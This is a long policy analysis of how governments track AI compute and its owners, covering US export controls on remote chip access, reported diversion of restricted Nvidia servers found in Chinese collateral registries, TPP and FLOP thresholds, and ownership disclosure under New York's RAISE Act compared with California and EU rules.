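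Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes a case from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips that a company in Jakarta operated. Aivres, the California server maker, was part of the supply chain. The United States banned the sale of such chips to China, but lawyers considered the rental legal.

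Export law had this gap because it developed around goods. BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent time on them elsewhere. BIS closed the gap with its rule of November 2026. It also claims that the ban on such rentals dates from 2023, which will probably surprise many companies in the region, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

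### What counts as suspicious

US law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports. Banks also have decades of examples of money laundering, such as a series of cash deposits just under a reporting limit. A provider that told a government about a customer's training run might breach its contract with that customer, and it would have few examples to guide it. A sudden jump in usage could mean that someone is evading a rule or that a startup is training its first large model.

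Compute providers have some reporting duties. Heim and colleagues mention laws on child sexual abuse material, which cover content that is itself illegal. But a training run is more often unlawful because of who ordered it or what they failed to report, and the provider can't learn either by inspecting the machines.

Checking customers is in one respect easier for a compute provider than for a bank, because few customers rent thousands of AI chips at once. The provider could have an employee review each of them. American financial institutions, by contrast, filed more than four million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far too many for officials to investigate individually.

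### Cutting off access does not recover a model

A criminal case in Singapore shows how much a freeze can preserve when the proceeds are money. Prosecutors accuse three officers of the Aperia group, a cloud business, of lying to server makers about who would use the machines they bought. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), police seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. They allege that about S$38 million of criminal proceeds went into buying the house. Although the money had become real estate, police could still find it and block the sale.

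Training turns compute into a model, which the developer can copy. Suppose a court orders the reseller to close the developer's account on day 99 of a 100-day run. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model in case of a breakdown, so the developer would lose perhaps a few hours of work and could finish the run on other chips. Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under half an hour.

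An order can still work if it arrives early, covers the provider's storage as well as its chips, and gives the developer no warning. If the only copies of the model are on the provider's disks, locking those disks keeps the model from the developer and preserves it for investigators. Money can also leave an account before a freeze, but the sender then no longer has it, whereas copying a model out leaves the original on the provider's disks.

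### Total processing performance and FLOP

Compute has no balances to check, so a disclosure rule has to rely on things a company can count, such as its capacity, the computation it has performed or its revenue.

US export rules measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same.

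The BIS rule on remote access applies when a foreign data center gives a company headquartered in China or certain other places access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. They would fit in 95 of the usual eight-chip servers and cost about $27 million at $35,000 per chip.

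TPP is a rate, like the speed of a car. Several AI laws, including California's, instead use 10^26 FLOP, which is an amount, like the distance traveled. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about utilization, the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so 40 percent is a reasonable figure. The calculation for 760 H100s then has three steps:

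- At peak, they perform 760 × 989 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second.
- At 40 percent utilization, they perform about 3 × 10^17.
- Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^17 gives about 330 million seconds, or ten and a half years.

To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, nearly 40 times as many. The table applies the same method to some other clusters. One row uses a threshold of 253,000,000 TPP from the January 2025 US rule, which BIS has since rescinded. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, that rule required a certification to BIS before the export of certain shipments above this size.

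| Cluster | H100s | TPP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access threshold | About 760 | 12 million | About 3,850 |
| The tile importer's lease, if the chips are H100s | 5,000 | 79 million | 585 |
| Certification threshold in the rescinded rule | About 16,000 | 253 million | 183 |
| The SPV's chips in the five-company example | 20,000 | 316 million | 146 |
| A 100-day training run | About 29,000 | 463 million | 100 |

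These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times if utilization stayed the same.

The remote-access threshold is far too low to single out companies training the largest models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security had a wider aim. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to computing power sufficient for training or running advanced models, and running a finished model takes much less hardware. Even for training, 760 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks.

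It also takes fewer chips to reach a fixed TPP threshold as chips improve. A Blackwell chip of the type INF Tech used has a TPP of roughly 40,000, judging by Nvidia's published speeds, so about 300 of them reach the 12 million threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, and could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 500 days.

### Three thresholds, three sets of companies

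California's law imposes its fullest duties on developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. The capacity, computation and revenue tests give quite different results when applied separately to three hypothetical companies.

| Company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than 10^26 FLOP? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tile importer, which rents out 5,000 H100s | Yes | No, because it trains no models | No. At $2 per chip-hour it earns at most $88 million a year |
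| A startup that rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days and then gives them up | Only during the run | Yes | No |
| A software company with $2 billion in sales and 200 H100s | No | No | Yes |

A law that required both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million would impose its fullest duties on none of them. That may be sensible for the software company, but the startup has trained a very large model. The startup would also escape a test that measured capacity only on 31 December, so companies should report their highest capacity during the year.

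Capacity is the only one of these measures that covers companies such as the tile importer, which hold chips for others. It is also the easiest to check, because an inspector can count chips after the fact. Cumulative computation is the most relevant measure for safety duties, but measuring it depends on logs. Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts and shows which companies can afford to comply, but it reveals little about what they have trained.

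### Adding up affiliates

A group could evade any of these thresholds by splitting itself into affiliates. Each of ten affiliates with 700 H100s would have about 11 million TPP, just under the remote-access threshold, while the group had 7,000 chips. Two affiliates with revenue of $300 million each would both stay below $500 million. One affiliate could also train a model with up to 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP and pass it to another, which would train it with the same amount again. Neither company would reach 10^26 FLOP, so the rule has to count all the compute used to train the model, whichever company used it.

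Adding up filings can also overstate the total. If the SPV, the operator, the reseller and the developer in the five-company example all reported the same 20,000 chips, an official who added the figures would get 80,000. Corporate groups avoid double-counting revenue by removing sales between their own members when they consolidate their accounts. No such standard exists for chips, so each filer should state its role and identify the machines by site or serial number so that the official can remove duplicates.

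The BIS rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing resources or workloads. A customer that spreads one training run over several sites would therefore exceed the limit if their combined capacity does. The rule might not cover a customer that ran ten separate experiments at ten unconnected sites with 700 H100s each.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

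A provider's billing records are enough to check many of these figures, since they show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the rental time and the chips' peak speed gives a ceiling on the computation. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for 100 days can't have performed more than 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so the billing records alone rule out a 10^26 FLOP run unless the customer used 8-bit arithmetic. With 30,000 chips the ceiling rises to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the provider also needs to know how much of the chips' peak speed the customer used to tell whether the run reached 10^26.

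Technical data can narrow this down. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. Power draw, network traffic and chip activity can reveal the difference without exposing any text or code. In 2024, Heim and colleagues described this as a probably feasible technique rather than a system in operation, and they listed resistance to evasion as an open problem. A customer might, for instance, deliberately vary its load to disguise training.

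Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't verify what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. It runs a program in a sealed part of the hardware and can produce evidence of what ran there, so a customer could prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest.

A chain of companies also splits the evidence among its members. The operator in the example can see 20,000 chips working together but knows only the reseller's name. The reseller knows the developer's name but may have no data on power or network traffic. Neither can report that a particular developer is training a large model unless they share records. A regulator could combine their reports if both companies identify the machines the same way.

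### Loans secured on chips

Chips fit financial rules much better than computation does. They are expensive, last for years and carry serial numbers, so their owners can borrow against them. A lender that accepts chips as security usually registers its claim to warn other lenders and to establish its right to the chips if the borrower fails. The lender has its own reason to describe the chips accurately, because a vague or false description could lead to a dispute over which ones it may seize.

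Registers differ in how much detail they require. An American lender can register a claim over "all assets" of a company without listing any machines. Some filings in China's central-bank registry list the make, value, location and serial number of individual servers. Reporters began using these filings in November 2026 to look for restricted chips.

### The Aperia servers in Shanghai

Bloomberg News reported on 13 November 2026 that servers with restricted Nvidia chips had been used as loan collateral in Shanghai. According to Nairametrics' *Jensen Huang scandal* (2026), which summarizes the report, a unit of Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing pledged 193 servers in January 2025 and valued them at 485 million yuan ($73 million). The Macedonian news site Denar.mk identifies the unit as Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng.

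| Server maker | Servers pledged | Nvidia chips inside | US export status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell | 22 | H800 | Restricted for China since 2023 |
| Super Micro | 52 | H100 or H200 | License required for China |
| Gigabyte | 119 | Not identified in the filings | Unknown |

Bloomberg traced the Dell servers furthest. A person familiar with the transaction said that Dell had originally sold them to Aperia Cloud Services in Singapore, which was an official Nvidia cloud partner at the time. Business Today reports that Bloomberg verified the serial numbers with a source who knew of the sale. The filings do not explain how the borrower acquired the servers, and nobody has established how they got from Singapore to Shanghai.

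Alice Huang, who once ran Megaspeed, founded Shanghai Longteng and gave up her shares in 2017. Denar.mk reports that the shares went to Huang Yu, reportedly her sister, who remained the majority owner until January 2026. A disclosure filed in late 2026 that listed only current owners would omit both women. One that also covered the previous five years would include Huang Yu but not Alice Huang. The documents do not show that Alice Huang had any part in obtaining the servers.

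Dell stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025, citing concerns about unauthorized diversion. Singapore's police arrested Aperia's chief executive the same month. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. The charges allege that, between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia's officers falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The police statement does not give the servers' destination, so the 22 in Shanghai may not be among them. Super Micro says it sold the 52 servers in compliance with US rules and is not affiliated with the Shanghai site.

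### What other collateral filings revealed

Reuters examined dozens of filings in the same registry and found up to 764 servers and computing modules, worth $270 million, in the financing records of companies linked to Alice Huang's family and associates (The Korea Times, *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China*, 2026). Reuters cautions that these records don't establish that the machines contained banned chips.

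One filing does contain a strong clue about the chips it covers. It describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each and a combined computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989 × 10^15 operations per second. That is about 966 trillion operations per second for each of the 1,024 chips. The H100's 16-bit speed is 989 trillion, so whoever filled in the form may have copied the figure for one chip and written the wrong unit. Either way, the chips were about as fast as an H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China in 2024. The H200 and H800 have the same peak speed as the H100, so the figure can't identify the exact model.

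The registry also lists network equipment, including more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards at the Shanghai site. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 servers use eight of these cards to link the chips, so 10,000 cards are enough for about 1,250 servers. That is more servers than Reuters counted in total, which suggests the site had, or was expecting, machines that no one had pledged.

A third investigation, by the *New York Times*, found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at companies in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) explains the method. The filings never mention Nvidia and describe the machines only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", so reporters compared the serial numbers with records on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte to identify the processors. Most were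 H100s and H200s, and 28 servers contained Blackwell chips. President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China in December 2025, but many of the filings predate that decision.

Bloomberg used a similar method for a second report on 27 November, which The Straits Times republished as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. Reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name that matched the product. Gigabyte declined to name the buyer, citing company policy. A government could demand the buyer's name, at least from a manufacturer within its jurisdiction.

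The three news organizations' totals can't be added together. Bloomberg and the *New York Times* both counted servers at Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng, and a company that refinances a loan may list the same machines again. Reuters notes that its dollar figures cover assets under financing arrangements, which may not be separate purchases.

### How far collateral records can help

The filings were informative because the borrowers had no reason to hide anything from the lender. A buyer who plans to divert servers must deceive the seller about the end user, but must later convince a bank that the servers exist. Bloomberg concludes that some Chinese lenders, including ones with government ties, knew restricted hardware was entering the country and were willing to lend against it.

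Borrowers may disclose less now that they know who reads the registry. Another company at the Shanghai site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, which makes the servers much harder to trace. A lender that takes a claim over the whole business, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex did with Megaspeed's Malaysian company Speedmatrix, does not have to list any machines. A company that pays cash for its servers has no reason to appear in a collateral register.

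A compute disclosure should ask for serial numbers, whether or not the machines secure a loan. An official could then compare a holder's filing with the manufacturer's sales records and with any collateral register. If Aperia had reported the 22 servers as being in Singapore while a bank in Shanghai was lending against them, anyone with both the filing and the bank's collateral list would have seen the conflict. Lenders outside China also have a reason to cooperate, because chips that a government may confiscate are poor collateral.

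### Leases, invoices, insurance and futures

Other financial records can reveal hardware. A leasing company keeps title to the machines, so it has the same interest as a lender in identifying them. Century Litong, a central company in the Reuters investigation, leased up to 512 servers under five arrangements in 2024. Its parent disclosed that it had guaranteed such leases, so someone who never saw the registry could still have found the connection.

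Tax invoices revealed another set of servers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes records from China's tax administration in which the server company Sharetronic sold 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell machines to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. That is about $300,000 per server, which fits the price of advanced AI hardware. Prices can also reveal that a shipment was mislabeled. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia labeled "storage chassis", at $264,108 per unit. Bloomberg points out that this is far too much for a storage chassis but normal for a server with H100-generation chips, and that the customs code on the document was for computing servers.

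Insurance records are less promising. An insurer needs to know what the equipment is worth, where it is and how well the building is protected against fire and power failure. It has little need to know who rents the machines, unless the policy also covers the owner's lost rent. These records could confirm that a site holds $700 million of chips but would rarely help identify the developer.

Financial contracts on the price of compute would reveal even less. Some firms publish indexes of the hourly cost of renting an H100, and a futures contract could pay out according to such an index. If the contract settles in cash, someone could buy exposure to the price of a million chip-hours without getting to use any chips, so a list of traders would not show who is training models. If the contract instead delivered computing time, whoever held it on the delivery date would get to use the chips. The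 provider would have to identify that holder before switching on the machines, however many traders had owned the contract earlier.

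## What AI laws require developers to disclose about their owners

A loan filing reveals a company's chips only if the company borrows against them. A law can instead require the company to report its owners directly, as New York's will from 1 January 2027. The requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Developers file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

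### Who files, and what the statement contains

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only a "large frontier developer" to file a statement. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and "person" includes companies, joint ventures and groups acting together. The developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Wherever it is headquartered, such a developer must have a current statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York.

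New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the text of section 1428, lists the contents of the statement:

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its name and every name under which it does business |
| Addresses | Its main place of business and each office in New York |
| Current owners, if private | Every person or entity that beneficially owns 5 percent or more |
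| Former owners, if private | Persons who beneficially owned 5 percent or more in the past five years, including in predecessors |
| Owners, if publicly traded | Only persons or entities that beneficially own 50 percent or more |
| Contacts | Three points of contact for government inquiries |

The law counts entities as beneficial owners, so an investment fund can appear on the list without any person behind it.

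The section requires developers to disclose little about their past apart from their former owners. A developer gives the names it uses now, so a company that had changed its name, as Aivres did, would not have to report the old one. Developers also do not have to disclose their formation date, lenders or compute suppliers, so Anthropic could file a complete statement without mentioning that it rents Colossus 1 from a competitor.

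Publicly traded developers have much less to report. A listed company in which no one owns half would file an empty list. This matters less for current owners, because US securities law already requires holders of more than 5 percent to report publicly. But only private companies have to report the five-year history, so a developer that lists its shares before its first filing never has to give New York the names of the investors who owned it while it was private.

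The 5 percent rule applies if either the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, and the 50 percent rule applies if either is publicly traded. Some developers therefore appear to fall under both, such as Google DeepMind, which is not publicly traded but whose ultimate parent, Alphabet, is. The section doesn't specify which rule prevails, so a cautious subsidiary would prepare both lists.

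### The meaning of "such owner"

The requirement to list former owners covers anyone who held 5 percent of "such owner or its predecessors", but the section does not use the word "owner" before that point. "Such owner" could mean the developer or each current shareholder on the list. If a venture fund owns 8 percent of a developer, the second reading would require the statement to list people who used to own 5 percent of the fund, rather than of the developer, and the developer may have no way of identifying those people.

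The lawmakers probably meant the developer. The next sentence requires "such owner" to file the list for a publicly traded company, and the developer is the one that files. Elsewhere, the section refers to ownership of the frontier model, which normally belongs to the developer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adopts this reading without comment.

"Predecessors" is also undefined. A rival that merges with a developer is presumably a predecessor, but it is less clear whether a bankrupt rival is one if the developer buys its models and hires its staff without acquiring the company itself. Yet an injured party would particularly want the names of the rival's former owners in such a case.

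The Department of Financial Services could settle these questions. Section 1428 lets it decide what the statement must contain, and section 1429 lets it make regulations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no such broad power. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from late November, cites the department's guidance on when quarterly risk summaries are due. The guide mentions no regulation on who counts as a beneficial owner, and none has come to light elsewhere.

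### Updates, penalties and publication

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the frontier model or if reported information changes materially. The section does not define a material change, but a new 5 percent shareholder probably counts as one. The five-year history partly guards against unreported changes. If an investor buys 7 percent in 2027 and sells it in 2028, and the developer considers neither change material, the investor's name should still appear among the former owners in the 2029 statement.

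The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of revenue even for the smallest developer that has to file. The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. Wiley's lawyers think these larger penalties cover a missing disclosure statement. They are probably right, because filing a statement is a way of transmitting it, and the fines in section 1428 are in addition to other penalties.

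The ban on operating without a current statement would cost a developer far more than these fines, but section 1428 does not expressly give the office power to shut down a model. A state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Developers must also pay the office's costs in "pro rata shares," but the section does not specify whether revenue, computing power or something else determines each share. A developer that does not pay may not operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can levy a penalty equal to the unpaid amount. The $1,000 daily fine does not apply to late payment.

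The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the section does not make clear whether their owners' names will also be public. The law would not need to exclude contact details if the list contained only company names, so the office may be free to publish the rest. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public-records law but does not mention ownership statements, so someone could request one. The department might still withhold parts of it under the general exceptions for trade secrets and privacy. New York was clearer in its LLC Transparency Act, which sends ownership reports to a confidential database, according to JD Supra's *Transparency Required, Clarity Not Included*.

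### A pooled vehicle that owns 6 percent

Suppose a private AI developer is worth $100 billion, and an investment vehicle owns 6 percent of it. One investor supplied 90 percent of the vehicle's money, and 200 smaller investors supplied the rest. A manager, who invested no money, decides how the vehicle votes its shares and when it sells them.

The developer must name the vehicle. Whether it must also name anyone behind the vehicle depends on the meaning of "beneficially own," which the RAISE Act does not define.

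| Possible meaning | Manager | Main investor | 200 smaller investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the shares in one's own name | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Power to vote or sell the shares, as in US securities law | Named, for 6% | Not named | Not named |
| Share of the developer's value, by multiplying the stakes | Not named | Named, for 5.4% | Not named |

Two developers with identical investors could therefore file different names, and each could defend its choice. If the main investor had supplied 80 percent instead of 90, even multiplying the stakes would leave that investor out, at 4.8 percent. The department could solve most of this by asking on its form who manages each listed vehicle and who supplied more than a stated share of its money.

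The investors could also use two vehicles with 3 percent each, both below the threshold. Because "person" includes a group acting in concert, the office could probably combine the stakes if the same manager controlled both. But it would first have to discover the connection without help from the statement, which would list neither vehicle.

### Pooled shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

Some SPVs already hold shares in AI developers instead of chips or data centers. Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, describes this market in *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Investors who could not buy shares in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic bought interests in vehicles that held the shares or claimed a right to them. Some bought digital tokens tied to the companies' value.

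Alon-Beck argues that the companies benefited from this. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company generally has to start reporting like a public company once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not meet certain tests of wealth or expertise. An investment vehicle usually counts as one shareholder of record, however many people invest through it. A private company could therefore raise money from thousands of people while having far fewer shareholders of record.

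On 11 May 2026, OpenAI announced that share transfers made without permission through special purpose vehicles, tokens, forward contracts and similar arrangements might be invalid under its corporate rules. The same day, Anthropic declared that transfers its board had not approved were "void" and that it would not recognize them on its books. Alon-Beck sees this as a cleanup before the companies sell shares to the public, after years in which they tolerated unauthorized transfers.

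The announcements could make the companies' shareholder records more orderly without revealing who bears the gains and losses on the shares. If a transfer is void, the original shareholder stays in the company's records, and the people who paid for the shares may have a claim only against the seller or the investment vehicle. An ownership statement based on those records would leave these buyers out.

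Most unauthorized vehicles are probably too small to reach section 1428's 5 percent threshold. In a developer worth $500 billion, a 5 percent stake costs $25 billion. A vehicle with $500 million would hold only 0.1 percent, and a hundred of them could together own 10 percent of the company without any reaching the threshold. The 6 percent vehicle in the example is more likely to be a large fund whose investment the developer approved, so the developer could have asked who was behind it before accepting the money.

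### Holders outside the law

The intermediaries described in earlier sections, including RiCloud AI and Megaspeed, could hold any number of chips without having to file in New York, as long as they trained no frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, license or host others' models are not frontier developers. The table applies the law to some of the earlier examples and two new ones.

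| Company | Files in New York? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tile importer, after leasing 5,000 chips | No | It has trained nothing |
| The SPV that owns 20,000 chips | No | It leases chips to others |
| A startup with no revenue that trains a model on 30,000 H100s for 100 days | No | It is a frontier developer but not a large one |
| A new subsidiary of a group with $2 billion in sales, starting a run above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Intended training and the group's revenue both count |
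| Another subsidiary of that group, which only owns chips | No | Its revenue counts, but it is not a developer |

If a rich group creates a new company to train a model, the law requires that company to file a statement before it finishes training, even if it was registered a month earlier and has no revenue of its own. But the statement does not have to identify the affiliates whose revenue made the company count as a large developer, so it can leave out the group's chip-owning subsidiary.

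Affiliates' revenue counts toward the revenue test, but their compute does not expressly count toward the compute test. A developer qualifies as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on a model. Two affiliates that split the training of one model could therefore both stay below the threshold. The office could again argue that the two acted in concert and count as one person, but a regulation that expressly added up affiliates' compute would be safer.

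### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds as New York's law and also adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's. Governor Hochul made closer alignment with California a condition of approving New York's law in December 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk. SB 53 requires developers to publish a website address and a means of contacting them, but not a statement of ownership. A developer could therefore comply fully in California without the state knowing who its shareholders are.

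Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance, and does not list an ownership statement among them. Auditors could in principle check who controls a developer, but they would have little reason to trace shareholders when auditing safety compliance.

Under the EU's AI Act, the responsible company is the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that pays a contractor to train a model and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider. New York's definition depends on who trained the model, so the contractor would be the more obvious developer there.

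The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which is a tenth of New York's threshold. The EU rule has no minimum revenue. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A provider from outside the EU generally also has to appoint a representative there whom officials can contact. The provider must state in its technical documentation how much computing power it used for training, but it doesn't have to name its shareholders there. A company that only owns the chips doesn't count as a provider.

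New York therefore requires developers to disclose more about their owners than California or the EU does. But its law may be changed or struck down. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a national standard of light regulation, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible targets.

### The federal plan for large clusters

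The US government once planned to collect information from companies that hold chips as well as those that train models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from both, using a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would report on their training, their safety tests, and who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would report its location and total computing power.

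The second group would have included companies that had never trained a model. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data center. At 8-bit speeds, reaching it would take about 50,000 H100s, or 20,000 Blackwell chips of the type INF Tech used.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make these reports regular. US companies above either threshold would notify BIS every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the companies would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

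BIS would have learned of a large holder from the quarterly notice before the holder's chips arrived, as long as the holder reported its plans honestly. The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for shell companies requires disclosure later, only after a company has stopped being a shell. But the quarterly notice covered clusters and training runs, not shareholders. BIS might have learned that an SPV planned to buy 60,000 H100s without learning who was paying for them, unless it asked in its follow-up questions.

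The proposal never took effect. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS issued a final rule.

### Regulating the company, the model or the cluster

New York's final version of the RAISE Act defines large developers by revenue instead of compute spending. The first version, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, with at least one model costing more than $5 million, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. At $2 per chip-hour, the startup that trains on 30,000 H100s for 100 days would spend $144 million, which would have made it a large developer under the first version. Under the final version, it is exempt from the ownership statement until it and its affiliates have earned $500 million in revenue in a year.

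Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that large AI developers should be regulated as organizations. They suggested that spending on AI research and development could determine which companies are covered. Much of what a safety law requires concerns the organization, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and controlling how employees use them. A company may also have dozens of models at different stages, and it would make little sense to assess its security separately for each.

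Training compute has also become a less reliable sign of what a model can do. Developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training total. They can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The first version of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models, and Falcon Rappaport & Berkman warned that this could cover companies whose own spending was far below the thresholds. A test based on the model must either miss these models or cover many small companies. A test based on spending avoids this choice because it exempts every company that spends little.

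But a large developer's most capable model would be no safer if the developer sold it to a company with revenue of $10 million. Section 1428 partly addresses this by requiring a new statement when ownership of the model changes, but the buyer would probably not have to file one because it trained nothing and earned too little. If the test were based only on the model, the same duties would still apply after a sale.

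New York requires a developer to file a statement only if it meets both a model test and a company test. This keeps the number of filers small and ensures that they can afford lawyers. It also lets a company avoid filing by failing either test, which a well-funded newcomer can do for years without intending to.

Neither test covers a company that only holds chips. A cluster test does, and it can apply before training begins, while officials still have time to ask questions. The usual objection is that a large cluster may be running finished models or forecasting the weather, and its owner may not know which. This is a strong objection to imposing safety duties on cluster owners, since an SPV with no employees could not test a tenant's model for dangerous abilities.

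The objection is much weaker for ownership disclosure, because an SPV knows who its shareholders and lenders are even though it may not know what runs on its chips. A rule can set a threshold for the cluster and require the company that holds it to file the form. The 2024 proposal worked this way but did not require holders to disclose their owners. Section 1428 does require ownership disclosure, but only from developers. A rule that combined the 2024 threshold with New York's disclosure requirements would probably have applied to VCI Asset Holdings 2, the vehicle with $5.4 billion to spend on chips for SpaceX, if it installed them in one cluster. The government would have to lower that threshold by a factor of more than ten to cover the tile importer, which has 5,000 H100s.

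## What chip sellers and compute providers must learn about their customers

The 2024 federal proposal would have required companies with large clusters to report directly to the government. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 relies mainly on their suppliers to collect the information. Anyone who sells advanced chips to a foreign data center now has to learn whom the data center serves and who owns those customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives some of this information, but most stays in the companies' files.

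BIS issued the rule in interim final form, so it applied at once, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Another new section, 743.10, requires monthly reports on some shipments to five countries.

### When a seller needs a license

Under section 744.24, a company needs a license to export advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data center that gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (the US measure of chip capacity). The same applies to reexports and to transfers within a foreign country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

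"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller doesn't have to be certain. The threshold quantity is small by industry standards. National Law Review calculates that four racks of Nvidia's GB300, with 72 chips each, exceed it.

As written, the threshold has no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for four hours exceeds the threshold, although at 40 percent utilization the chips could perform only about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, less than one twenty-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP in New York's law.

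BIS also maintains that an older control, section 744.23, already required a license in some of these cases. According to WilmerHale, BIS applies it when a restricted company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data center's compute. The two controls cover different arrangements because this test depends on the customer's share of the data center.

| H100s in the data center | Rented by one restricted company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than half the compute? |
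|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | No (7.9 million) | Yes |
| 2,000 | 800 | Yes (12.7 million) | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | Yes (19.0 million) | Yes |
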